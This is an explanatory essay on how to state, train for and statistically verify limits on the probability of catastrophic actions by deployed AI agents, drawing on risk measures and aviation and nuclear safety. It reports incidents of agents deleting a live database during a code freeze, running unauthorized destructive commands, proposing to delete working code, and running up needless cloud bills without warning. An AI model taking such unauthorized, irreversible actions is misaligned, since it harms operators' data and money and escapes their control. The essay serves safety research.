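# Setting and verifying acceptable probabilities of catastrophic behavior in deployed AI agents

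## What a limit on catastrophic failure has to state

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools to run commands, edit files, query databases, send messages and sometimes spend money, often over dozens of steps without a person choosing each one. Catastrophic behavior is an action or chain of actions by an agent that causes severe and largely irreversible harm. Nobody can show that an agent will never do this, so whoever deploys one accepts some probability of it, knowingly or not. A limit makes that acceptance explicit by setting the highest probability of catastrophic behavior that a deployment may have, per stated unit of use or time.

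Small probabilities grow with use. Suppose an agent fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that the uses are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. A single use then passes without failure with probability 1 − p, and n uses in a row all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. Whatever remains is the chance of at least one failure:

P(at least one failure in n uses) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

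If p is one in a million, the formula gives about a 0.1% chance of at least one failure over a thousand uses. This is close to n times p, as it is whenever that product is small. Over a million uses, the chance is 63%. The average number of failures in a million uses is exactly one, but some runs of that length contain two or three, and 37% contain none. Over a billion uses, the average is a thousand failures, and the chance of seeing none is less than 1 in 10^400.

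A billion uses is ordinary for the larger products. OpenAI told developers in September 2026 that more than 35 million people a week were using ChatGPT Work and Codex, its coding and work agent, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). Each use can involve many tool calls, which are single actions such as opening a file or running a command. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 635,886 runs of coding agents on the code-hosting site GitHub and found an average of 45.6 tool calls in each run that left a log. If each of the 35 million users started one run of that length a week, they would generate about 1.6 billion tool calls, and a failure rate of one in a million per call would mean about 1,600 failures a week. Because this estimate combines figures from different products, it is reliable only to an order of magnitude.

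The formula holds when uses fail independently. Copies of one model share the same flaws, so real failures tend to cluster. For a given average rate, clustering makes a year without failures more likely but increases the average number of failures in years that have any.

### Probabilities, estimates and bounds

A frequency records what has happened, such as two failures in three million tasks. A probability describes what the agent is disposed to do in a given setting, and the frequency is evidence about it. The two are close for common events but can be far apart for rare ones. If the true probability of failure is one in a million per task, no trial of 100,000 tasks can produce a frequency that matches it. About nine in ten such trials will show no failures, and the rest will show a frequency of at least one in 100,000, which is at least ten times too high.

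Engineers distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which comes from randomness in what a system does, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance of its true failure rate. Suppose one developer knows that its agent fails at random once in a million tasks. Another thinks its agent is almost certainly harmless, but sees one chance in a thousand that it has a hidden flaw that would make it fail once in every thousand tasks. Given what each developer knows, both agents have a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any one task. Over a billion tasks, however, the first agent will fail about a thousand times, while the second will most likely never fail but has one chance in a thousand of failing about a million times.

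Testing helps only with the second agent. Five thousand trial tasks would expose its flaw, if it has one, more than 99% of the time. The first developer would learn almost nothing from the same tasks, and no amount of testing would make the first agent safer. A single probability that combines randomness with ignorance hides how much of the uncertainty more evidence could resolve.

People easily confuse a limit, an estimate and a confidence bound, because all three can take the form "one in a million". The limit is a decision about how much risk to accept. The estimate is the best guess at the actual probability. The confidence bound is a value that, at a stated confidence such as 95%, the true probability does not exceed. Suppose an agent completes 100,000 test tasks without a failure. The simplest estimate of its failure probability is zero, but the 95% bound is about three in 100,000,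 because an agent with that true failure rate would still get through the whole test about one time in twenty ((1 − 0.00003)^100,000 ≈ 0.05). This test can't establish whether the agent meets a limit of one in a million, because the estimate is below the limit but the bound is about thirty times the limit.

### What "less than once in a million" leaves out

"The agent fails less than once in a million" sounds like a limit. Nearly every word in it leaves a choice open.

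A limit on catastrophic failure needs a threshold that outsiders can check, measured in people hurt, money lost, records destroyed or hours of outage. Some statutes set theirs in deaths and dollars. Without a threshold, "failure" could mean anything from a misformatted date to a wiped server. Existing severity scales are of limited help because each is specific to the study that made it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models and measured how often they broke rules separately from how severe the violations were, which they scored as low, medium or high. They also left safety out of their overall reliability score, reasoning that an average would hide catastrophic harm in 1% of cases behind good behavior in the other 99%. But their examples of high severity include an incorrect financial transaction, which in a customer-service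 test may be only a wrong refund.

Then comes "a million", without a noun. The AgentLogs data let one see how much the noun matters, since Richards and colleagues counted tasks, sessions and tool calls separately. A task there is an assignment from a developer, usually tied to one proposed change to the code. A session is one execution of the agent on that task, and a task may need several. Suppose the agents behind those logs failed exactly once in a million, and apply that rate to each unit in turn:

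| Unit of exposure | Number in the dataset | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 363,624 | 0.36 | 30% |
| Session | 635,886 | 0.64 | 47% |
| Tool call | 28,487,431 | 28 | over 99.99% |

Studies don't use the same names for the units of an agent's work. Richards and colleagues point out that other studies often use "session" for a whole conversation, which corresponds to a task in their own data. The Microsoft logs they cite contain 95.1 million turns in 13.5 million conversations, so a reader who mistook one unit for the other could be off by a factor of seven.

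For most purposes the task is the best unit, because operators can count tasks and a catastrophe will often take more than one call. Prompts are a poor unit because software can generate many of them. In the real sessions behind *TraceDance* (2026), a system that turns records of agent use into tests, people had written only 30.8% of the input turns that reached OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The software around the model generated the rest, including reminders and scheduled wake-up messages. Hours can understate use because one person can run several agents at once. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. But *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point each week, so an hour on the clock can contain three agent-hours.

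Tasks differ greatly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, while at the peak in early January, one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. A failure probability per task is therefore an average over a reference distribution, which is a set of inputs and situations in stated proportions. An agent's failure rate is defined only relative to such a distribution.

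The sampling method can unintentionally change the reference distribution. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. Nearly half were for software engineering, and Anthropic warns that sampling by call over-represents work that takes many calls. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are customer service, with 5 calls each and a failure probability of one in 100,000, and the other half are coding, with 50 calls each and a failure probability of one in a million. The average failure probability per task is 5.5 in a million. A tester who picks tool calls at random from the logs and examines the tasks they came from will pick a coding task ten times out of eleven, and will estimate 1.8 in a million, about a third of the true average.

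Reference distributions also go out of date. Johnston and colleagues report that the share of individual Codex users who gave it at least one job that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. A limit based on January's mix of tasks would not have matched the work users were delegating by June.

An average failure rate over ordinary tasks doesn't measure the risk from attackers. An input that turns up once in a billion ordinary tasks adds almost nothing to the average, however badly the agent handles it, but an attacker who discovers it can send it every minute. Rabanser and colleagues exclude attacks and study only natural variation and incidental faults. A limit can reasonably exclude attacks too, as long as it states the exclusion and something else covers them. Alternatively, a limit can specify the attacker's means, such as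 the number of attempts and the kind of access, and cap the probability that such an attacker succeeds.

A limit on "the agent" also has to state whether it applies to what the model attempts or to what gets past the safeguards. Anthropic found that 80% of the tool calls in its sample came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. If a model attempts something catastrophic once in 10,000 tasks and a human reviewer stops 99 of every 100 attempts, the rate of actual harm is one in a million tasks, a hundredth of the rate of attempts. But users sometimes switch review off. New users of Claude Code let it act without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. With no review in 40% of tasks, the rate of harm in this example rises to about 41 in a million,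 even though the model has not changed. Anyone who counts a safeguard toward a limit therefore has to keep checking that it is switched on.

The sentence also doesn't specify a time period. A constant rate per task permits more catastrophes each year as use grows, and the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in six months. A limit per task therefore has to state a time period and a maximum number of tasks within it. "Less than" also needs a confidence level. Without one, the developer can meet the limit with an estimate of zero from a test far too small to detect any catastrophic failures.

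With the gaps filled, the sentence might read:

> The probability that the agent fails catastrophically must stay below one in a million per task between 1 January and 31 December 2027, over at most ten million tasks. A catastrophic failure means that the agent destroys customers' production data that cannot be restored within 24 hours, or causes direct losses above $1 million. A task is everything the agent does from when a user assigns it work until the user accepts or abandons the result. The probability is an average over tasks drawn at random from the previous quarter's customer traffic. The limit applies to the agent together with its permission prompts and the operator's backups, and it excludes tasks into which an outsider has planted instructions. The developer must demonstrate compliance at 95% confidence before release and again each quarter.

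The full version permits an average of just under ten such events in the year. An operator who finds that intolerable needs a lower limit, but could not have known this from the short version.

### Testing the definition of the event

The clause about destroyed data is less precise than it looks when applied to real failures. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) draws on 16,586 issues, the bug reports and complaints that users file publicly on GitHub, from the repositories of 13 models and tools, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which issues described a safety failure, leaving 789, of which human annotators confirmed 547. The study concerns harm during ordinary work, with no malicious user involved. In 134 of the 547 incidents, the annotators found what they call destructive operations, irreversible commands that delete data, code or system files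 without authorization. Of the 547, they rated 176 high in severity and 150 critical, the top of a five-point scale.

None of these counts can be converted into a failure probability, because the study records confirmed failures but not the tasks that went well. Al Hasan and Biswas state that they cannot estimate failure probabilities per task. If users ran a billion tasks with these tools, the rate of destructive operations was about one in 7.5 million tasks assuming they reported every one, but about one in 7,500 assuming they reported one in a thousand. People also tend to report failures they notice and resent, so the collection overrepresents visible and severe failures.

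The same gap weakens a bolder claim in the paper, that the risk of catastrophic failure rises with an agent's freedom to change its environment. Bug fixing and setup work account for more than 65% of the incidents, but users may give agents more of that work than of any other. The severity figures are somewhat better evidence. About two thirds of the reported failures in bug fixing and in setup were of high or critical severity, against less than half in documentation and optimization. But these figures measure how bad the reported failures were, not how often failures happen. AgentLogs includes sessions whatever their outcome, so it provides the denominator for a rate, but it has no labels for harm. Estimating the rate would require both incident reports and session logs for the same product.

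"Critical" also covers more than catastrophe. Al Hasan and Biswas reserve the score for immediate, irreversible harm, and their examples are 3,000 lines of deleted code and $2,400 of wasted cloud spending. Those are real losses, but far less severe than the harm a limit on catastrophic behavior should address. Irreversibility alone is also too broad a test. Anthropic judged 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample irreversible, and its example is an email to a customer. The definition must require the event to be both severe and hard to undo, and must give a threshold for each.

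Suppose an agent deletes a production database, the live data a business runs on, and the operator has a backup. An agent from the software company Replit did delete a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. On the scale that Al Hasan and Biswas use, severe damage that people can repair with a lot of manual work scores four, and irreversible damage scores five. The same command can therefore earn either score, depending on whether there is a backup, which the agent may not know. Under the limit above, the deletion is not a catastrophic event if the operator restores the database within 24 hours.

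Permanent data loss seems a better basis for a limit on harm than the deletion itself, because people care about the lost data, and a limit that counts every deletion gives operators no credit for keeping backups. Deletions are easier to test, since a tester can observe them in a sealed-off copy of the system but can't see the state of every customer's backups. Counting only permanent losses would also give two customers running the same agent different failure rates if their backups differed. If the limit is based on permanent loss, a backup should count only if the operator has recently restored from it and the agent has no permission to delete it, since otherwise a single mistake could remove both the data and the backup.

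An action that someone blocks at the last step raises a different problem. In one of the GitHub issues, an agent relied on a documentation file that was eight days out of date, concluded that a working login system was broken, and proposed to delete the code and rebuild it. The agent later wrote that it "would have broken a working production system". The deletion did not go ahead, but Al Hasan and Biswas still cite the incident under lost functionality. It would count as zero under a limit on outcomes, and also under a limit on the agent together with its safeguards, because the safeguards worked.

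When an agent proposes a catastrophic action and a person stops it, the agent has still failed completely, and the damage was avoided only because someone was paying attention. Counting such cases as catastrophes would overstate the harm, but ignoring them would discard the best warning available, because blocked attempts far outnumber completed ones wherever the safeguards work. The practical answer is to set one limit on attempts and another on harm, and to log every blocked attempt against the first. The limit on attempts needs a rule for when an attempt begins. A command that a permission check rejects clearly qualifies, but a plan that the agent writes down and then abandons by itself probably should not.

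Harm that builds up from many small actions is the hardest case for the definition. A developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a 35-megabyte dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month, duplicated other paid services, and gave no warning. Six months later the developer received a bill of $2,400 for something that should have cost about $30. No single tool call was a disaster, and a reviewer checking them one at a time could have approved them all. Anthropic's API study cannot detect harm of this kind because it examines calls in isolation and cannot reconstruct the longer sequences they form.

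Defining the event over a whole task, including all losses that follow within a fixed window such as twelve months, would count the bill. But it would miss a large loss spread across many tasks. If an agent made the same error for a thousand customers, the excess cost would be about $2.4 million, well over the $1 million threshold in the limit above, but no single task would come near that threshold. The clause on losses therefore has to add up the damage from every task that shares the same cause.

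## Expected loss, chance constraints and conditional value at risk

The sample limit above caps the probability that a task causes more than $1 million of losses. A limit of that form is a chance constraint. A developer can instead cap the average loss, or the average over only the worst outcomes. Let L be the loss from one task, which varies with the input and with the model's random output. The three forms are:

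- Expected loss: E[L] ≤ b
- Chance constraint: P(L > c) ≤ δ
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR): min over t of { t + E[(L − t)₊] / (1 − α) } ≤ b

E[L] is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. (L − t)₊ equals L − t when that is positive and zero otherwise. CVaR at level α is the average loss over the worst 1 − α fraction of outcomes, which is the worst 0.1% when α = 0.999.

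*Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) introduced the formula for CVaR for use with investment portfolios. The formula finds the point t where the tail begins by minimizing the sum of two terms. As t rises, the first term grows at rate 1 and the second shrinks at rate P(L > t)/(1 − α), so the sum falls while more than 1 − α of outcomes lie above t. It stops falling at the value at risk (VaR), the lowest amount that the loss stays within with probability at least α. A chance constraint with δ = 1 − α is equivalent to requiring that VaR be at most c.

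Consider three agents, each of which either completes a task without loss or fails at a fixed cost:

| Agent | Loss on failure | Probability of failure | E[L] | P(L > 100) | VaR, α = 0.999 | CVaR, worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 1/1,000 | 0.2 | 1/1,000 | 0 | 200 |
| B | 1,000,000 | 1/1,000 | 1,000 | 1/1,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| C | 1,000,000 | 1/10,000 | 100 | 1/10,000 | 0 | 100,000 |

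All three satisfy P(L > 100) ≤ 1/1,000, although a failure by B causes 5,000 times as much loss as one by A. Their VaR is zero because each completes at least 99.9% of its tasks without loss. The worst 0.1% of tasks are exactly the failures for A and B, but only a tenth of them are failures for C. The rest of C's worst 0.1% cause no loss, so the average loss across that group is 100,000. Losses that jump from zero to a fixed amount violate the continuity assumption in Rockafellar and Uryasev's first paper, but *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* extends the theory to them.

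Tightening the chance constraint to 1/10,000 perversely rejects A, which can never lose more than 200, and accepts C, which can lose a million. Raising c to 1,000 without changing δ correctly accepts A but still accepts B. Expected loss puts the agents in a more sensible order, but C has the same expected loss as an agent that loses 100 on every task, whose CVaR is only 100.

In the table, CVaR is exactly 1,000 times the expected loss. This ratio is fixed whenever all the losses fall within the tail fraction, so CVaR adds no information in that case. It becomes useful once an agent also has routine losses. If C also lost 1,000 on every task that went well, its expected loss would rise elevenfold, to about 1,100, while its CVaR would rise by less than 1%.

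### Adding losses together

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. If one loss is at least as large as another in every situation, its risk must be at least as large. Adding a fixed amount to every loss must raise the risk by that amount. Doubling every loss must double the risk. The risk of two losses together must not exceed the sum of their separate risks, a property called subadditivity.

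VaR is not subadditive, meaning that the VaR of a combined loss can exceed the sum of the separate VaRs. If two copies of agent B work on independent tasks, each has a VaR of zero, but the chance that at least one fails is 0.1999%, so the VaR of their combined loss is 1,000,000. Approving each copy separately under P(L > 100) ≤ 1/1,000 therefore permits a pair that breaks the same limit. CVaR is subadditive. In this example it is 1,000,000 for each copy and 1,001,000 for the pair, well below the sum of 2,000,000. Heath, one of Artzner's coauthors, objected in a talk with the same title as the paper that VaR does not let a firm allocate risk limits among its activities.

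Coherence does not account for interactions between agents. Its subadditivity condition compares the risk of two losses added together with the risks of each loss taken separately, and it assumes that deploying the agents together does not change the losses either can cause. Suppose one agent can write code but can't release it, and another can release code but can't write it. Together they can do damage that neither could do alone, and no risk measure computed from their separate records would include that damage.

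### Infinite averages and harms without a price

Some losses have no finite average. Suppose an agent's probability of causing a loss above x is 0.1/x for every x from 100 upwards. This agent meets the constraint P(L > 100) ≤ 1/1,000, like the others. Losses ten times as large are ten times as rare, so each tenfold range (100 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000 and so on) adds the same amount to the expected loss, about 0.23, and the sum is infinite. CVaR is also infinite at every level, because it is an average over the same tail. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) accordingly defines both VaR and CVaR for losses with a finite mean, although VaR is finite in this example.

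Real losses have a ceiling, since there is only so much to destroy, but the choice of ceiling can largely determine the expected loss. If the probability of a loss above x falls as slowly as 0.01/√x, a ceiling of one trillion gives an expected loss of about 20,000, and a ceiling of 100 trillion gives 200,000. Hardly anyone could justify choosing one of those ceilings over the other. Test data don't reveal this problem, because the average of any finite sample is finite even when the expected loss without a ceiling would be infinite.

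A similar difficulty arises when people can't agree on a dollar value for a harm. Suppose that one agent destroys $1 million of property once in 1,000 tasks, and another causes a death once in 10,000. Their expected losses are equal if a death counts as $10 million. The second agent looks safer if a death counts as less than that, and the first looks safer if it counts as more. CVaR also requires a dollar value for a death. A chance constraint requires only a decision on which outcomes are bad enough to count, and a developer can set one limit for deaths and another for financial losses. Neither limit requires converting deaths into dollars, but whoever picks the two probabilities still has to judge how much worse a death is than a large financial loss.

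### Training under a limit

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect reward. Its usual model is the Markov decision process, in which the agent repeatedly observes a state and chooses an action, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on that state and action. A constrained Markov decision process also assigns a cost to each action and limits the expected total cost.

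Safe RLHF applies a constraint on expected harm to language models. It builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's preferences between answers. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes Safe RLHF as learning one model that scores helpfulness, r, and another that scores harm, c, then maximizing E[r] subject to E[c] ≤ d. In practice, the algorithm maximizes E[r − λ(c − d)] and adjusts λ, the weight on harm, during training.

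Because the constraint limits average harm, a model can satisfy it while causing rare disasters. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) makes this criticism and proposes RAD, a method based on stochastic dominance. RAD requires that the trained model be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given level of harm. A trained model that met this requirement would satisfy every chance constraint and every CVaR limit that the reference model satisfies. But if the reference model fails catastrophically once in 10,000 tasks, the trained model may fail as often.

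Other methods put the tail directly into the training objective. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a form of risk-averse RLHF that maximizes the average reward over the worst fraction of possible responses to each prompt. This addresses unlucky samples, but a rare prompt to which every response is bad still counts only in proportion to how often it comes up. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) applies chance constraints, the subject of a 1959 paper by Charnes and Cooper, to the fine-tuning of language models.

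For an agent, the loss that matters builds up over a whole run, so Chow and colleagues limit the total loss of a run with either a chance constraint or a CVaR constraint. Their algorithm runs the agent many times and uses the results to update together the cut-off t in the CVaR formula, the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), and the multiplier λ. They proved that it converges to a locally optimal policy, meaning one that small changes can't improve. They tested it on deciding when to stop and accept a price, and on choosing advertisements, where the worst case is lost revenue.

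Their method adds the running total of costs to the state, and an agent with a loss limit needs that figure. Suppose a run may lose more than 1,000 only with some small probability. An agent that has already lost 900 should act more cautiously than one that has lost nothing, even if both face identical files and servers. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) likewise lets the policy depend on the history of the run.

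Once the total loss passes the threshold, however, a chance constraint gives the agent no reason to limit further damage. A run that loses a million counts as one violation, just like a run that loses 1,001, whereas a CVaR constraint also counts the extra loss.

Discounting can also make a constraint understate the risk of late catastrophes. Many reinforcement-learning methods multiply costs by a factor below one for each step of delay, and *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* defines its constraint on a discounted total. With a factor of 0.99, an agent's deletion of a database at step 500 counts only 0.7% as much as the same deletion at the start. Chow and colleagues leave discounting out of their chance-constrained problem, reasoning that in engineering a future threat often matters as much as a present one.

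Training also cannot correct a failure that never occurs during training. If a failure occurs once in ten million runs, one million training runs will probably never produce it, and the algorithm will then proceed as if the failure were impossible.

### Calibrating a filter to a tail limit

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and filter its output. Conformal risk control uses a sample of past cases to choose how strict the filter must be, so that the risk on new cases from the same source stays below a target. It requires no assumptions about how the model works. The original method controls only the expected loss.

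*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) extended it to CVaR. People and an automatic scorer both rate the harm of several responses to each prompt in a set. For each possible cut-off on the automatic score, the method discards the responses at or above it, takes each prompt's worst remaining human rating, and computes the CVaR of these ratings across prompts. It then adds a margin for sampling error and picks the loosest cut-off for which the total is below the target at that cut-off and at every stricter one. In use, the system samples responses until one scores below the cut-off, or declines to answer.

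With 95% confidence, the CVaR of the human ratings then stays within the target, no matter how poor the automatic scorer is. A poor scorer only makes the system discard more good responses. But the guarantee is asymptotic, so it becomes exact only as the number of prompts grows without limit. It also assumes that ratings have a known maximum and that future prompts come from the same distribution.

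The experiments used Llama 2 7B to generate 40 responses to each of 10,000 prompts from a public collection meant to provoke toxic text. A toxicity classifier stood in for human raters, and a deliberately biased version of it served as the automatic scorer. After calibration on 6,000 of the prompts, the method kept CVaR within the target on the remaining 4,000, for the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of outcomes. The worst 10% contains 600 calibration prompts, but the worst 0.1% would contain only six.

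The same method can fail undetected when applied to rare catastrophes. Suppose an operator calibrates agent C on 6,000 tasks. There is a 55% chance that none of them goes wrong. In that case the estimated CVaR is zero, and so is the margin, because the method computes it from the spread of the observed losses. The operator would report an upper bound of zero for the worst 0.1%, when the true figure is 100,000. The theorem requires a continuous distribution of losses, so this result does not contradict it, but this version of the method cannot be used for yes-or-no failures.

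Chen and colleagues also tested two variants that are valid for samples of any size. Both assign the maximum possible loss to the part of the tail that the sample is too small to constrain. With 6,000 prompts and 95% confidence, the simpler variant assigns the maximum loss to the worst 1.75% of outcomes. For any smaller tail fraction, its bound on CVaR equals the maximum loss, so the sample adds no information.

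Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, derived another guarantee for finite samples, this time on average over possible calibration samples instead of with 95% confidence. Their formula includes one imaginary extra case with the maximum loss, B. After N calibration cases without any loss, the lowest bound it can give on CVaR is

B / ((N + 1)(1 − α))

provided that 1 − α is larger than 1/(N + 1). Otherwise the bound is B. If the maximum loss is 1,000,000, then 9,999 flawless tasks bound the CVaR of the worst 0.1% at 100,000. For the worst 0.01%, the bound is the full 1,000,000. For the worst millionth, any bound below the maximum requires at least a million flawless tasks.

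Better mathematics can't remove this obstacle without further assumptions. An agent that causes the maximum loss once in 10n tasks has about a 90% chance of getting through n calibration tasks without a failure, even though its CVaR over the worst 1/(10n) of outcomes is the maximum loss. If it does, a method that assumes nothing about the distribution can't tell it from a harmless agent. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes conformal guarantees as holding "at the calibration scale". Predictions beyond that scale have to assume something about the shape of the tail.

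Identifying which tasks to refuse is harder than refusing more of them. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) shows that if a model's average loss is μ and the target is a, on a scale where the largest loss is 1, any filter must refuse at least (μ − a)/(1 − a) of inputs. For a model that makes errors on 24% of an extraction task and has a target of 10%, the minimum is 15.6%. For an agent that fails catastrophically in two tasks per million and has a limit of one per million, the minimum is about one task in a million. Kotte also found that a filter calibrated on one dataset missed the target on another in 14 of 16 transfers.

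*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller that copes with changing inputs by adjusting the filter after every response. The controller tightens the filter when recent losses run above the target and loosens it when they run below, while updating its estimate of where the tail begins. Even if an adversary chooses the inputs, the CVaR of the losses over T rounds exceeds the target by at most an amount that shrinks as 1/√T. In tests on Llama 3.2-3B, the controller kept the CVaR of the worst 15% close to its target while the researchers made the responses steadily more toxic.

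The guarantee weakens quickly as the tail gets smaller. If the largest loss is 1, the possible excess is roughly 30/√T for the worst 10% and 250,000/√T for the worst 0.1%. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 100,000 rounds in the first case and six trillion in the second. These are worst-case figures, and the controller did far better in tests. A more basic objection is that the controller learns from losses that have already happened. That is reasonable for toxic comments, but the first irreversible loss may be the one the limit was meant to prevent.

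Khosravi and Huo (2026) object in *Conformal Selective Acting* that online methods of this kind bound only long-run averages. Their alternative keeps a running statistical test for each possible cut-off and lets the model act only at cut-offs that have passed. The error guarantee then holds at every moment, which suits an operator who may stop or inspect the system at any time. The method must still collect enough evidence for each cut-off before the model may act at it.

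### Matching the form to the harm

A chance constraint is the right limit for a yes-or-no catastrophe, such as the permanent loss of customers' data. If the event has probability p and a loss of 1, and everything else has a loss of 0, then the expected loss is also p, and CVaR is p/(1 − α) until it reaches its maximum of 1. Below that maximum, limits on the three quantities are equivalent, and the chance constraint is the simplest to state. A developer can train an agent to meet it with an ordinary constrained Markov decision process by counting a loss of 1 the first time the event occurs in a run. Tail measures are worth their extra complexity only when failures differ in size.

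For graded harms, CVaR is the better choice if the losses share a unit and have a defensible maximum. Otherwise, several chance constraints can provide much of the same protection against large losses. If P(L > 100,000) ≤ 1/10,000 is added to the original limit, agents A and C pass and B fails, and no estimate of the maximum loss is needed. Expected loss remains the natural limit for routine costs such as wasted cloud spending, where the total bill matters more than any single task.

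For a long sequence of actions, the limit should apply to the undiscounted total loss over the period people care about. Agent C has a CVaR of 100,000 over the worst 0.1% of tasks, but if it handles 10,000 independent tasks a year, its average loss over the worst 0.1% of years is about 5.7 million.

Long runs also need limits that apply during the run. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2002), in *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement*, give the arrival of new information as one reason why risk over several periods differs from risk over one. Suppose agent C can cause its loss only after it obtains administrator access, which happens in 1% of tasks. At the start of a task, its failure probability is one in 10,000, below a limit of one in 1,000. Once it has access, the probability is one in 100, ten times the limit. An operator who applies the limit again at that point would stop the agent or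 send the task to a person.

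## How aviation, nuclear power and industrial safety set their limits

Once a developer has chosen the form of a limit, someone has to pick the number. Regulators have done this for aircraft, reactors and chemical plants for decades. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) judge that such methods are still used comparatively little for the most advanced AI. People writing about AI agents already cite the best-known figures, sometimes without their units or the assumptions behind them.

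### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation's best-known limit is one in a billion per flight hour. The current US text is the Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B, 2024), an advisory circular that explains how manufacturers of large aircraft can show that their systems are safe. It replaced a 1988 version. An appendix traces the figure to the British aviation authority's work on Concorde in the 1960s.

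The British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and estimated that aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of them. They reasoned that a new design should therefore have no more than one such accident per ten million hours. Checking that total would have meant analyzing every hazard on the aircraft, so they assumed that no more than 100 failure conditions could be catastrophic and gave each an equal share:

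(10⁻⁶ × 10%) / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of all flight controls, whatever combination of faults causes it. The figure of 100 such conditions per aircraft is a convention. European regulators wrote in *AMJ 25.1309*, an older version of the guidance, that they assumed it "arbitrarily". An aircraft with 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, would average one severe accident from its systems every million hours, the same rate as the British estimate for severe accidents from all causes.

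Aviation's limit on catastrophic failures applies to each failure condition separately, not to the aircraft as a whole. Rabanser and colleagues cite it as a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, but an aircraft with 100 conditions at that limit would average one catastrophic failure every ten million flight hours. The FAA also warns that its figures are not accident-rate goals.

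Less severe failures may happen more often:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

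This amounts to one chance constraint for each level of severity. Data on component failures are imprecise, so the FAA accepts calculated results up to about three times the last two figures.

Meeting the probability limit is not enough by itself. With narrow exceptions, no single failure in an aircraft may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable the failure. The FAA treats multiple failures as one unless the manufacturer can show they are independent. By that rule, a mistake by an AI agent and the same mistake by a reviewer built on the same model would count as a single failure.

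The FAA also considers it infeasible to put a probability on errors by pilots or mechanics. A manufacturer that relies on a pilot's response has to show that the pilot will notice the warning and can reasonably be expected to act in time.

### Reactor accidents and the people nearby

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission started from the people who live near a reactor. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) traces how the agency arrived at two health objectives in 1986, seven years after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant:

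- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

Industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed converts these into 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million per year of plant operation.

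Nobody can observe risks that small, so the NRC works with the frequency of events inside the plant. Severe damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. The 1986 policy also proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but left "large release" undefined. After years of trying to define the term, the staff concluded in 1993 that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the Commission let them stop trying. For operating reactors, the NRC now uses the frequency of a large early release, one that happens before people nearby can evacuate, with a guideline of one per 100,000 reactor-years.

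These numbers are consistent. If containment fails in one of every ten core-damage accidents, a ratio the NRC approved for some newer designs, a core-damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ gives a release frequency of one in 100,000 (10⁻⁴ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵). At that frequency, a plant meets the first health objective if an average person within a mile has at most a 5% chance of dying in such a release (10⁻⁵ × 5% = 5 × 10⁻⁷).

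In 1981 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, defended the core-damage limit of one in 10,000 per reactor-year by working out what it meant for the whole expected fleet. The group wanted accidents as serious as Three Mile Island to happen no more than once every several decades. With 300 reactors, the limit allows about one accident every 33 years on average. An AI developer could set a limit per task in the same way, by dividing the tolerable number of catastrophes per year by the number of tasks its agents are expected to perform in a year.

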